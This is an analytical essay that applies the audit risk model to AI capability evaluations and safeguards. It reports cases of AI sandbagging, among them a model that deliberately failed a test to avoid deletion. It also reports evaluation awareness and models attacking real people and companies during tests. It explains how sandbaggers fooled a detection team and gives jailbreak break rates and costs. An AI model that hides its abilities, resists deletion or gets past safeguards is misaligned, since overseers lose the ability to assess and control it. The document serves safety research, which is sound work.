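| Margin (points) | Pass mark | Missed, true ability 50 | Missed, true ability 60 | Flagged, true ability 40 |
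|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 87% | 39% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 42 | 50% | 8% | 8% |
| 15 | 35 | 16% | 0.8% | 33% |
| 19.5 | 30.5 | 5% | 0.1% | 58% |
| 24.3 | 25.7 | 1% | Under 0.1% | 82% |

A margin equal to the average gap misses half the models at the threshold. Reducing that to 5 percent requires a margin of the average gap plus 1.645 standard deviations. Models further above the threshold are easier to catch, so the third column gives the highest DR that under-elicitation alone can cause. A developer can state this ceiling without knowing how many models lie near the threshold, which is an advantage over the posterior calculation. The drawback is that the evaluation flags more than half of the safe models at 40.

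The ceiling's reliability depends on the assumed distribution. GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5 to 71 percent was a gap of 66 points, more than eight standard deviations above the mean in this example. Under a normal distribution, a gap that large would essentially never happen. The model of Bova and colleagues implies an exponential distribution instead, in which large gaps are more common. With the same mean of 8 points, the chance of a gap above 15 points is 15 percent, almost the same as under the normal distribution. But a 5 percent ceiling requires a margin of 24 points instead of 19.5, and a 1 percent ceiling requires 37 instead of 24.3. The lower the risk a developer wants to claim, the more the claim depends on rare large gaps, about which there is least evidence.

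The most direct evidence would come from testing older models again with newer methods and recording how far each score rose. Suppose a developer used the largest of these gaps as the margin. To be 95 percent confident that no more than 5 percent of future gaps would exceed it, the developer would need 59 independent cases, by the same arithmetic as for clean test runs (0.95^59 is just under 0.05). With six cases, its confidence would be only 26 percent. Several models from one company, tested with similar software, would not be fully independent, so they would count as fewer cases.

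In their 2026 budget measurements, McFadyen and colleagues report a gain of 11.7 ± 11.0 points on FrontierMath. If the second figure is a standard deviation across models and the gains are roughly normally distributed, a margin of about 30 points is needed to keep the chance of a larger gain at or below 5 percent. For SWE-Bench Pro, where the gain was 0.3 ± 0.3 points, a margin of less than one point would be enough. Both margins cover only the extra budget and repeated submissions in that study, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

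Evaluators can shrink the margin they need by raising the budget until the score stops improving. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on this basis. But a plateau can mislead, because a limit on time or steps can also stop a score from rising. A small gain from the last increase in budget can mislead too. TerminalBench scores rose by only 1.3 points between the usual budget and the larger one, yet all six models were still improving when they reached the cap.

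If the score is still rising, the margin has to reflect the resources available to the actor in the hazard definition. AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. If each doubling of tokens raises the success rate by the same amount, that amount is about 5.4 percentage points. Evaluators who stopped at 50 million tokens would then need to allow about 11 more points for an attacker who could use 200 million.

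Researchers can hide only abilities that they have already seen, so experiments with hidden abilities, like those of Greenblatt and Roger, cannot measure a gap that no one has yet managed to close. Adding a margin to a score also cannot compensate for a route to harm that the evaluators never tested, or for a test task that the attacker can bypass.

A margin is also valid only for a limited time. If the hazard definition covers the first six months after release, the margin has to allow for improvements in prompts, software and training methods over those six months. After that, the developer has to test the model again. But if the developer has published the weights, the margin has to be large enough to cover improvements for as long as people use them.

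## What if the model hides its abilities?

A safety margin can cover an elicitation gap only if the gap comes from the evaluators' methods, because evaluators can then measure it on earlier models and expect a similar gap on the next one. A model that sandbags controls how far below its full ability it scores, so gaps measured on models that don't sandbag can't be used to predict its gap. It can aim to score below any pass mark, and if evaluators test it again with a larger budget or better software, it may recognise the second test and hold back again.

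Auditors make the same distinction when they examine company accounts. An error is unintentional, while fraud is deliberate, and whoever commits it usually tries to hide it from the auditor. (Older papers call deliberate misstatements "irregularities".) The audit formula uses the same terms for both, and accounting researchers have long disputed whether it should.

### Errors, fraud and the expected audit

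Errors give the auditor a problem of estimation and sampling. A tired clerk enters wrong figures about as often whether the auditor will check 50 invoices or 500. Cook (1996) explains in *Signalling Game Models of the Auditing Process* that early theoretical models of auditing assumed throughout that nothing the auditor did could change how likely a misstatement was. Cook objects that managers care how the audit turns out and can influence it.

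Dassiou and Glycopantis (2019), in *The importance of reputation in the auditing of companies*, accept the assumption for accounting mistakes but call it naive for fraud. A manager tempted to commit fraud considers how thorough the audit will be, and the auditor tries to anticipate the manager. Shibano (1990), in *Assessing Audit Risk from Errors and Irregularities*, used the term "strategic audit risk" for the risk that the auditor gives a wrong opinion when the people being audited can plan around the audit.

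Suppose a fraud would bring a manager $1 million if the auditor misses it and cost the manager $4 million if the auditor finds it. The manager can expect to profit whenever the chance of detection is below 20 percent. From past years, the auditor puts inherent risk at 5 percent. The company has no useful controls, and the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5 percent. The formula then gives an allowable detection risk of 0.05 / 0.05, or 100 percent, so the auditor need not test at all. But a manager who expects no test gains by committing the fraud. The 5 percent estimate of inherent risk held only while managers expected a serious audit, so it stops holding when the auditor uses it to justify skipping the tests.

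Game theorists look instead for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own. In Cook's second model, the auditor divides limited effort between finding errors and preventing fraud. In a numerical example, making in-depth investigation cheaper lowers the rate of fraud, but making routine testing cheaper may raise it. Steps that reduce the risk of missing errors can therefore increase the risk of missing fraud. For some costs the model has more than one equilibrium, and Cook concludes that there may be no single correct figure for audit risk when both sides act strategically.

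Dassiou and Glycopantis reach a similar result with a different game, in which the manager can offer the auditor a bribe. If the auditor's reward for uncovering fraud is larger than the bribe, the manager stays honest in every equilibrium. If the bribe is larger, the manager commits fraud and the auditor takes the bribe in the only credible equilibrium. A company's risk of fraud can therefore depend on what its auditor stands to gain, although auditing standards treat inherent risk as a property of the company alone.

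These are theoretical results about perfectly calculating players, but practising auditors also seem to treat fraud differently. In *The audit risk model, business risk and audit-planning decisions*, Houston, Peters and Pratt (1999) gave audit partners and managers one of two cases, each with a material misstatement that had already been discovered. The misstatement was an error in one case and an irregularity in the other. The participants assessed the components of the audit risk model and planned the audit. The audit risk model described their planning for the error but not for the irregularity. The experiment can't show whether the auditors were right to depart from the formula, but it weakens the argument that the formula should be used for concealment because auditors use it that way.

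The parallel with AI is imperfect because a manager decides whether a fraudulent misstatement will exist at all, while a model that already has a dangerous ability can only show or hide it. Strategy therefore changes inherent risk in an audit, but for AI it mainly affects detection risk (DR).

### A floor on detection risk

Let s be the chance that a hazardous model conceals its ability. (The letter stood for sampling risk in an earlier formula.) DR is then an average over the two kinds of hazardous model:

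DR = (1 − s) × DR(honest) + s × DR(concealing)

Suppose 10 percent of hazardous models hide their abilities (s = 0.1), and the evaluations miss 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 hazardous models, the evaluations would miss 90 of the 100 that hide their abilities and 90 of the 900 that don't. Detection risk (DR) is then 180 in 1,000, or 0.18.

Now give the evaluators unlimited test items and perfect elicitation of honest models. The first 90 misses disappear and the second 90 remain, so DR cannot fall below 0.09. The table shows the same calculation for other values of s, always with a 90 percent chance of missing a model that conceals:

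| s | DR if DR(honest) = 0.10 | DR if DR(honest) = 0.01 | Floor, with DR(honest) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.108 | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 0.180 | 0.099 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.450 |

Making the tests ten times better at catching honest models reduces DR by a factor of less than six in the second row and by less than half in the third.

Better tests for honest models also increase the share of missed hazards that involve concealment. With s at 0.1 and DR(honest) at 0.1, half of the missed models are concealing their ability. When DR(honest) falls to 0.01, 91 percent of them are, so a developer with excellent tests for honest models should expect most of the hazards it still misses to involve deliberate concealment.

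Extra items leave the floor in place only if they don't help expose concealment. A clumsy sandbagger might succeed by accident in 1 percent of attempts, and more runs would then catch it as readily as an honest model with that success rate. A careful sandbagger fails every item for the same reason, so more runs don't help catch it. In this respect concealment is a nonsampling risk, but an awkward one, because the evaluators' choice of test can affect its size.

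### An exercise in catching sandbaggers

Evaluators can lower the floor by reducing DR(concealing). Taylor and colleagues tested how well current methods do this, in the exercise where one team trained underperforming models and another tried to find them. They ran two games, each with five new models (two sandbaggers and three benign ones). The first game was a trial, and the main results come from the second.

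In the final game, the detection team received five models and their scores on tests of reasoning, programming, hacking, science and noughts and crosses. It did not know how many of the models were sandbagging. It could compare each model with a weaker one that it knew to be honest, but not with the other four. To win, the team had to give every sandbagger at least a 90 percent chance of sandbagging and every benign model at most a 50 percent chance, with readable evidence for each accusation. The other team had given some models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make false accusations more likely.

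The final game had two phases. In the first, the detection team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. These are the overall probabilities of sandbagging that it gave:

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
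|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the team had judged one of the five models correctly. It was confident that only Cedar, a sandbagger, was fit to deploy. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team gave extreme figures because of the rules for winning, but its ranking was also wrong, since it trusted Cedar more than any benign model.

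Reading transcripts failed because Cedar's wrong answers looked like those of a genuinely weaker model. Prompts meant to draw out hidden ability or a confession did not reliably separate the two either. The probes did better, correctly giving Cedar high scores on several tests. But they also reacted to a benign model's double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

The team changed its assessment of Cedar after training the model on a single correct answer from the test in question, which made its scores jump. On this evidence, the team also cleared Maple. It ran out of time to do the same training with Oak on the hacking tasks, but lowered its suspicion of Oak anyway. In the end, it judged two of the five models correctly.

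Analysis after the game suggested that training would probably have exposed Oak as well. Taylor and colleagues recovered the full performance of every sandbagging model by training it on one correct demonstration from the test it was sandbagging on. Training on a different test worked if the model was also sandbagging on that test, but it did not expose a model that held back on only one kind of task. Training the models to stop refusing requests did not work.

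The method produced false positives because some benign models also improved after training, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* distinguishes removing sandbagging from detecting it, because the training was reliable only for removal.

For the audit formula, removing sandbagging matters more than detecting it, because DR depends on whether evaluators find the ability, not on why it was missing from the first result. If a benign model improves after training, the higher score is still useful because it reveals an ordinary elicitation gap. Detection also matters because, as AISI points out, a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. Evaluators who caught a model hiding its hacking skills would have to raise s for its other abilities, and would have less reason to trust its good behaviour elsewhere.

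### What the exercise leaves open

Taylor and colleagues state that ten models and one detection team do not allow them to estimate a detection rate, so these results cannot supply a value for DR(concealing). In each phase of the final game, the team correctly accused one of two sandbaggers. Those two were not a random sample of all sandbaggers, since their makers designed them to win, but even if they had been, the result would fit any true detection rate between about 1 and 99 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

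Nor does the exercise provide a value for s. Two models in five were sandbaggers because the organisers decided on two.

It is harder to tell how far the results apply to a model that nobody trained to underperform. In an informal commentary, two members of the project, Taylor and Bloom, point out that such a model could be either easier or harder to catch than the game's sandbaggers, which had learned to underperform almost by reflex, without having to think about it. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons would probably have to work out when and how to do so, and its written reasoning might reveal this. In the trial game, one sandbagger that made obviously deliberate mistakes was easy to catch.

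However, a model with a reason to hide its abilities might resist the training that worked so well here. A single demonstration may have been enough only because the trained habit was shallow. Taylor and Bloom add that their sandbaggers probably had no internal representation of themselves as sandbagging, which may have weakened methods that look for one. Both sandbaggers in the final game also came from the same original model, so the exercise covered little variety.

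A computer could check the answers to all the tests, so good demonstrations were easier to find than they would be for open-ended tasks. The detection team took its demonstrations from a stronger model, which the developer of the world's most capable model would not have. AISI notes that outside evaluators often have no access to a model's training or internal activity. Without that access, they can use only the methods that did worst, which rely on transcripts and prompts.

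### Recognising a test

A model that holds back only during tests must first recognise that it is being tested, so researchers closely watch evaluation awareness, which has become common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's tests of models before their release. In 96 percent of runs in one of these tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

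The 96 percent figure covers cases where the model considered whether it was being tested, and it may not have concluded that it was in all of them. The test also concerned alignment, meaning how the model behaves, rather than what it can do. Most importantly, a model that recognises a test may still do its best.

For a given model and test, the relation is:

Chance of concealing = chance of recognising the test × chance of concealing once it has

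If models recognised tests only 2 percent of the time, selective concealment could happen at most 2 percent of the time. At 96 percent, there is almost no such limit, and the rate of concealment depends almost entirely on the second factor, how often models hide their abilities when they recognise a test. Evaluators can therefore no longer rely on low awareness to rule out frequent sandbagging, though the higher recognition rate is not evidence that models are doing it.

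Even the first factor is hard to measure, because models do not always mention what they have noticed. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model recognised 80 percent of evaluations as such, up from 72 percent for its predecessor, but mentioned this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. Counting only these mentions would have suggested that awareness was falling. In June 2026, Anthropic likewise called the rate of awareness in Claude Mythos 5 significant and said the awareness was "not always verbalized".

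Anthropic has since looked for unspoken awareness of being evaluated in its models' internal activity. cheema (2026) discusses the results for Mythos 5.2 in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43 percent of transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, internal signs of awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much awareness changed those choices, or even in which direction.

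Evidence from elsewhere shows that awareness can change conduct in either direction, though most often it seems to improve it. In a talk summarised as *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported that covert harmful behaviour became more frequent when awareness was removed and less frequent when it was added. A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 had a similar result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave the model a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

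The Fable result is also relevant to the 96 percent figure, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The model can evidently act on the information that it is being tested. But peralice calls the work very tentative, and it measured the effect in only one task. The effect was a change in how honestly the model worked, and nothing in the work suggests that the model hid a skill.

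In other cases, a model that believes it is in a test holds back less. During an AISI hacking evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and attacked them. This belief is almost helpful for a dangerous capability evaluation, because the model shows more of what it can do.

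Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes other combinations of awareness and conduct. In some transcripts, the model's internal activity indicated that it thought it was being tested, although it never said so, and it behaved well. In others, it apparently believed that evaluators were checking whether it would refuse a request, and it complied anyway. If awareness can accompany better conduct, worse conduct or no change, evaluators cannot convert an awareness rate into a value for s.

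### How common is sandbagging?

The same Anthropic document provides the best direct evidence that sandbagging is rare. Anthropic had another AI model check 500 randomly chosen transcripts from automated tests of chemical and biological weapons skills, run on a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, and 300 from automated hacking tests. None scored above 1 out of 10 for signs of sandbagging. Anthropic also found no sandbagging when it monitored the use of Mythos 5.1 inside the company.

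The test results are some evidence against concealment. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and that it was one of the company's two strongest configurations yet at hacking. A model that hid every dangerous ability would not have produced these results. They are weaker evidence against selective concealment, because a model could show the abilities its developer already expects and hide only those that would take it over the next threshold. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 was below its next weapons threshold.

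The strength of the evidence from the 800 transcripts depends on how well the rating model recognises sandbagging. If it catches every case, the rule of three puts the rate of sandbagging below about 0.4 percent of transcripts. If it catches one case in ten, the bound rises to about 4 percent, and if it catches none, the transcripts set no bound. Anthropic calls the audit lightweight and concedes that a sufficiently clever model might fool its assessments. In the game, people who spent far longer on each model read transcripts from a sandbagging model and still declared it fit to deploy.

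The units also don't match, because the 800 transcripts come from one model, while s is a proportion of hazardous models. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of hazardous models conceal their abilities, a developer would need 59 independent hazardous models, all known to be honest. No such collection exists, and it is hard to see how anyone could confirm that every model in it was honest.

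Suppose a developer starts with a 5 percent chance that a particular hazardous model is hiding its abilities, and an audit that never accuses honest models finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, if the audit would catch 90 percent of models that hide their abilities, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent. If it would catch 20 percent, the chance falls only to about 4 percent. How much the developer learns from finding nothing therefore depends on the audit's detection rate, which Taylor and colleagues could not estimate.

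Today's models would probably have to plan sandbagging in writing, where monitors could read it. This was a strong reason to think sandbagging is rare while it was clearly true, but it is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are fading, some of them faster than AISI had expected. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Apollo Research (2026) also expects more capable models to be better at hiding their awareness of tests.

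At least one model has also underperformed deliberately. IAPS describes an experiment in which a model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. The experimenters had made success dangerous to the model, so the case shows that a model can sandbag unprompted when it has a motive, but not how often ordinary evaluations give it one.

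On balance, the evidence favours a low rate in present models: auditors have looked and found nothing, and models keep displaying dangerous abilities in tests. But "low" is a judgment and not a measured frequency, and it has to be very low before a developer can ignore it. The table gives the largest s that is compatible with a posterior risk of 5 percent after a clean result. It assumes that the evaluations never miss an honest model and never flag a safe one, and r is the prior hazard probability:

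| r | Largest s if evaluations miss 90% of concealing models | Largest s if they miss 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | Any value |
| 0.3 | 14% | 41% |
| 0.6 | 3.9% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 0.6% | 1.9% |

For a weak model, a developer can be very unsure about s and still make the case for release. For a model that general benchmarks suggest is over the threshold, the developer can make that case only if fewer than one in a hundred hazardous models hide their abilities, and no audit published so far can support a figure that precise. Moving from the middle column to the right-hand one triples the s that a developer can tolerate. The most promising way to make that move is to train the model on correct demonstrations before testing it. This requires access to the model's training and a person or system that can do the dangerous task correctly.

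## Can the chance that safeguards fail be measured?

When a clean evaluation result is not enough to justify releasing a model, the developer has to rely on safeguards. In the formula, lowering control risk (CR) from 1 to 0.1 reduces the joint risk as much as making the evaluations ten times less likely to miss a hazard. Auditors have detailed rules about the evidence they need before claiming such a reduction.

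### The rule of maximum control risk

Under the current international standard on assessing risk, auditors may not rely on controls they have not tested. Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB) adopted this standard unchanged as *ASA 315 Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2020). If auditors do not test the controls, they must treat the risk of material misstatement as equal to inherent risk, so control risk (CR) is 1, however good the controls appear. The PCAOB assumes in its appendix on sampling that no control is completely effective, so CR never reaches 0.

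Auditors distinguish a control's design from its operation. To evaluate the design, an auditor asks whether the control could prevent or correct a material misstatement if it worked as intended. The auditor also confirms that the company uses the control, and asking staff is not enough to establish this. Even then, the control may not have operated all year, since staff might complete a well-designed bank reconciliation in March and skip it in August. Under PCAOB's *AU Section 319*, an older US standard, auditors needed evidence of both design and operation before they could lower their assessment of control risk (CR).

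In a companion standard, ASA 330, the AUASB sets out how much testing an auditor needs to do. The more an auditor relies on a control, the more persuasive the evidence must be, and the evidence must cover the whole period of reliance. The auditor must retest any control that has changed in a way that matters since the last audit. Some unchanged controls can wait until the third audit, but the auditor must test controls over significant risks in every period of reliance.

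An auditor is also not allowed to infer from a lack of misstatements in other tests that controls work. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows of no weapon made with its model's help has not shown that its filters work, because perhaps nobody has tried to get past them.

### Testing AI safeguards

Applied to AI, the distinction between design and operation suggests different tests for each safeguard:

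| Safeguard | Question about design | Test of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Does the training cover the requests in the hazard definition? | Attack the released version repeatedly |
| Misuse classifiers (programs that block harmful inputs or outputs) | Can they recognise the relevant content? | Confirm that they run on every product, then try to get harmful content past them |
| Account monitoring | Would the rules flag a misuser in time to matter? | Plant suspicious accounts and record how quickly staff close them |
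| Weight security | Could the defences stop the attacker in the hazard definition? | Stage a theft and review access records for the whole period |

Refusals and classifiers are the easiest safeguards to test, because testers can attack them thousands of times without harming anyone. But the results go out of date quickly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tracks how models respond to biology requests, and its scores change from one day to the next. SecureBio takes this as evidence that developers keep modifying their safeguards.

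Auditors can avoid repeatedly testing an automated control by testing the company's procedures for preventing unauthorised changes to the program. A developer could similarly record every change to its classifiers and repeat the attacks after each one. But an unchanged classifier may still fail later because attackers have found a new way round it, whereas an unchanged accounting program treats the same invoice the same way every time.

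Weight security is the hardest to express as a probability, because thefts are rare and a victim may never notice one. Suppose a developer knows of no theft in 36 months. If each month counts as an independent trial, this record is compatible with a theft risk of up to 8 percent a month, or a 39 percent chance of at least one theft over the six months in the sample hazard definition. The true risk may be far lower, but 36 months without a known theft is too short a record to establish that.

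Developers also need to keep evaluations out of CR, because the formula already counts them towards detection risk (DR). GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) lists evaluations before release among five safeguard practices, alongside data filtering, further training, monitoring and access control. That grouping makes sense for describing a developer's defences as a whole, but not for estimating CR.

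### What a break rate measures

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, has measured how well the safeguards of 54 models resist attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards, called a "break". The one-attempt column below gives this rate for three models released in November 2026. The other columns show the chance of at least one break over more attempts, if every attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed.

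| Model | Weapon type | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | Chemical | 5.7% | 69% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Biological | 6.2% | 72% | 99.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Chemical | 2.3% | 37% | 90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Biological | 3.3% | 49% | 97% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Chemical | 1.4% | 25% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Biological | 2.9% | 44% | 95% |

A developer that entered 5.7 percent as CR would therefore assume that each attacker gives up after one try. The 69 percent is not CR either, because real attempts are not independent. If the same few attacks always work and all others always fail, repeating a failed attack never helps, and an attacker who knows a working one succeeds on the first try.

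Results from Gray Swan's public competition suggest that success depends heavily on the attacker. Over 12 days in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and achieved 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8 percent. If everyone had sent the average of more than 1,200 messages, and each message had an independent 2.8 percent chance of success, practically all of them would have achieved a break. Only 1,179 people, or 26 percent, did, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Many of the others may have sent only a few messages, but skill probably explains part of the difference.

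A break also may not give the attacker usable help, because the answer may be wrong, incomplete or too hard for the attacker to carry out. Anthropic notes that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is. If only one break in five gave usable help, the chance of getting any usable help in 20 independent attempts against Gemini 4 Neon's chemical safeguards would fall from 69 to 20 percent.

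Account monitoring can reduce the risk much further when an attacker needs several answers. Suppose each failed attempt has a one in ten chance of getting the account closed. At a break rate of 5.7 percent, the attacker has a 38 percent chance of getting one answer before losing the account, but less than a one in 10,000 chance of getting ten. This protection largely disappears if the attacker can easily open new accounts or finds a jailbreak that works every time.

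A break rate for the model alone leaves out the protection that other safeguards provide. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds that current evaluations focus largely on safeguards in the model itself and do not cover all the others, including access controls and monitoring after release. GovAI also recommends publishing how often safeguards block harmless requests. Without that figure, readers could not tell whether a model has a low break rate only because it refuses nearly everything.

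### Stronger attackers and imperfect graders

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, shows how much the choice of attacker can matter. The researchers counted "universal" jailbreaks, which they defined as attacks that work on at least 75 percent of the dangerous requests in a field. They tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and another 500 put together by an experienced tester.

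Against Grok 4.5, 6 percent of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one field, compared with 77 percent of the expert's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2 and 46 percent. The safeguards were the same within each comparison, so any estimate of control risk (CR) has to specify the attacker's skill. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

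Neither method found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues estimate, with 95 percent confidence, that if one exists in any given field, finding it with their tools and methods would cost an attacker at least $14,200. They left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can work particularly well against the most robust models.

They also did not check whether the answers were accurate or would give an attacker real help. However, they cite research suggesting that more capable models lose little ability when someone jailbreaks them. A developer should therefore be cautious about assuming that most breaks yield poor answers.

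Tests on this scale depend on automated graders to decide which attacks succeeded. Timm and colleagues checked their grader against human judgments of 600 responses, then had people recheck every disagreement without knowing the earlier verdicts. The grader missed 23.6 percent of the real successes and counted 2.3 percent of the failures as successes. The miss rate was 33 percent in biology and 11.4 percent in cybersecurity.

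When a grader misses successful attacks, safeguards look better than they are. If 60 of 1,000 attacks on biological safeguards succeed and the grader misses a third of those 60, the developer measures a break rate of 4 percent instead of 6 percent.

Grading errors can matter more when a jailbreak must reach a pass mark to count as universal. With the same miss rate, a jailbreak that works on 90 percent of biological requests would appear to work on only 60 percent, too few to count. Even one that always worked would score 67 percent. In the random search, Timm and colleagues found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four main models. The safeguards may explain much of this result, but the grader may also have missed some universal jailbreaks. It cannot have missed all of them in every test, because the expert's combinations produced ten against an earlier model, Grok 4.3.

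Timm and colleagues argue that missed successes do not affect how the models compare. That is enough to rank them, but a developer estimating control risk (CR) needs the actual success rate.

When breaks are rare, false alarms make the measured success rate too high. If 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed, a grader with the overall error rates would catch about 8 of them and wrongly count about 23 failed attacks as successes, so a true rate of 1 percent would look like about 3 percent. The human check also included 200 responses from two robust models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none was a real success, so the check can't be used to estimate how often the grader misses successes against robust models, for which a developer would most want to claim a low CR.

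### From attackers' effort to a risk estimate

Testers can measure how hard it is to get past safeguards, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) concludes that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. The paper also recommends giving testers extra advantages, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than the testers do.

The most detailed proposal for making the connection is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). It starts with a model that evaluations have already found dangerous without safeguards. Testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many they obtain and how long it takes. Whenever the developer would have banned a tester, it adds time to the tester's record instead, because a real ban would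 interrupt the search for weaknesses. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round a ban.

The developer then estimates how much time a novice would need to cause the harm and how many novices would persist that long. In an invented example, a novice needs 1,000 hours without the model and 300 hours with an unprotected one, and anyone who persists long enough succeeds. Getting past the safeguards adds 400 hours, for a total of 700. If 1 percent of novices would persist for 1,000 hours, 2 percent for 700 and 10 percent for 300, the unprotected model adds 9 percentage points to the success rate and the protected model adds 1. The safeguards therefore leave about 11 percent of the added risk.

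The safeguards leave 67 percent of the risk if they add only 100 hours and 7 percent of novices would persist for 400 hours. They leave all of it if someone publishes a jailbreak that works immediately.

The 11 percent is closer to CR than a break rate is, because it reflects both effort and determination. But it describes the average novice. If 100 novices tried independently, each with a 2 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87 percent. Without the model, it would still be 63 percent. The developer must therefore decide whether its hazard definition concerns one attacker or all of them.

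Like a capability test, the estimate depends on representative requests, testers who are more competent than the novices they stand in for, and a model that behaves the same way in testing as in use. The developer also needs a good estimate of how long people would keep trying, which Clymer and colleagues base partly on expert judgment.

Their proposal also covers the period after release. Testers keep looking for weaknesses, and the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access before the estimated risk exceeds its limit. In their example, the developer must be able to do this within a month. Auditors have a similar rule that evidence must cover the whole period of reliance.

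### Deployments without safeguards

A developer may offer the same model with different safeguards to the public, to vetted researchers and to its own staff. GovAI therefore recommends judging safeguards separately for each major deployment. A CR measured on the public version doesn't apply to a version without its filters.

Safeguards are often weakest inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use "helpful-only" models for research and may let an internal system change code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. The company knows its employees, which makes some misuse less likely. But an employee could still misuse a model deliberately, and a model with these permissions could cause harm by itself.

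The incidents of July 2026 show why the difference matters. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards in the test during which its models broke into Hugging Face (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI's monitoring also failed to flag what the models were doing. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the public versions' monitoring and classifiers when they hacked three companies during testing.

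Evaluators who want to see everything a model can do have good reason to disable its refusals. But the model can then cause harm during the evaluation, before the developer knows the result. In such a test, control risk (CR) depends on whatever still contains the model, such as an isolated computer network. If the developer has not tested that containment, CR is 1 under the auditor's rule.

Outsiders can do little to check any figure for internal use. Kwon and Casper found that new laws in California and New York explicitly cover internal use but do not define when it is "extensive" enough to trigger some duties. Companies must give regulators summaries of the risks, but not the underlying evaluation data, and neither law provides for independent verification. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes further disclosures, which could go into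 both public reports and confidential reports to regulators. It gives particular attention to models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, safety research and maintaining the systems that developers use to build and run models.

### What internal auditors could test

Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board, and could examine safeguards that outside testers cannot reach. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* proposes that they cover the model, the systems around it and the company's decision-making. In those systems, they could check whether staff without permission can reach an unreleased model, whether logs record the relevant activity, and whether warnings lead to action. They could also examine how the weights are protected, since refusal training cannot replace that protection.

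According to the proposal, evidence about a model's own safeguards goes out of date fastest because attack methods and models keep changing. Access controls and logging change more slowly. Major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss two or three releases. Auditors would need to repeat the attacks on refusals and classifiers for each release, but could test access controls and logging less often.

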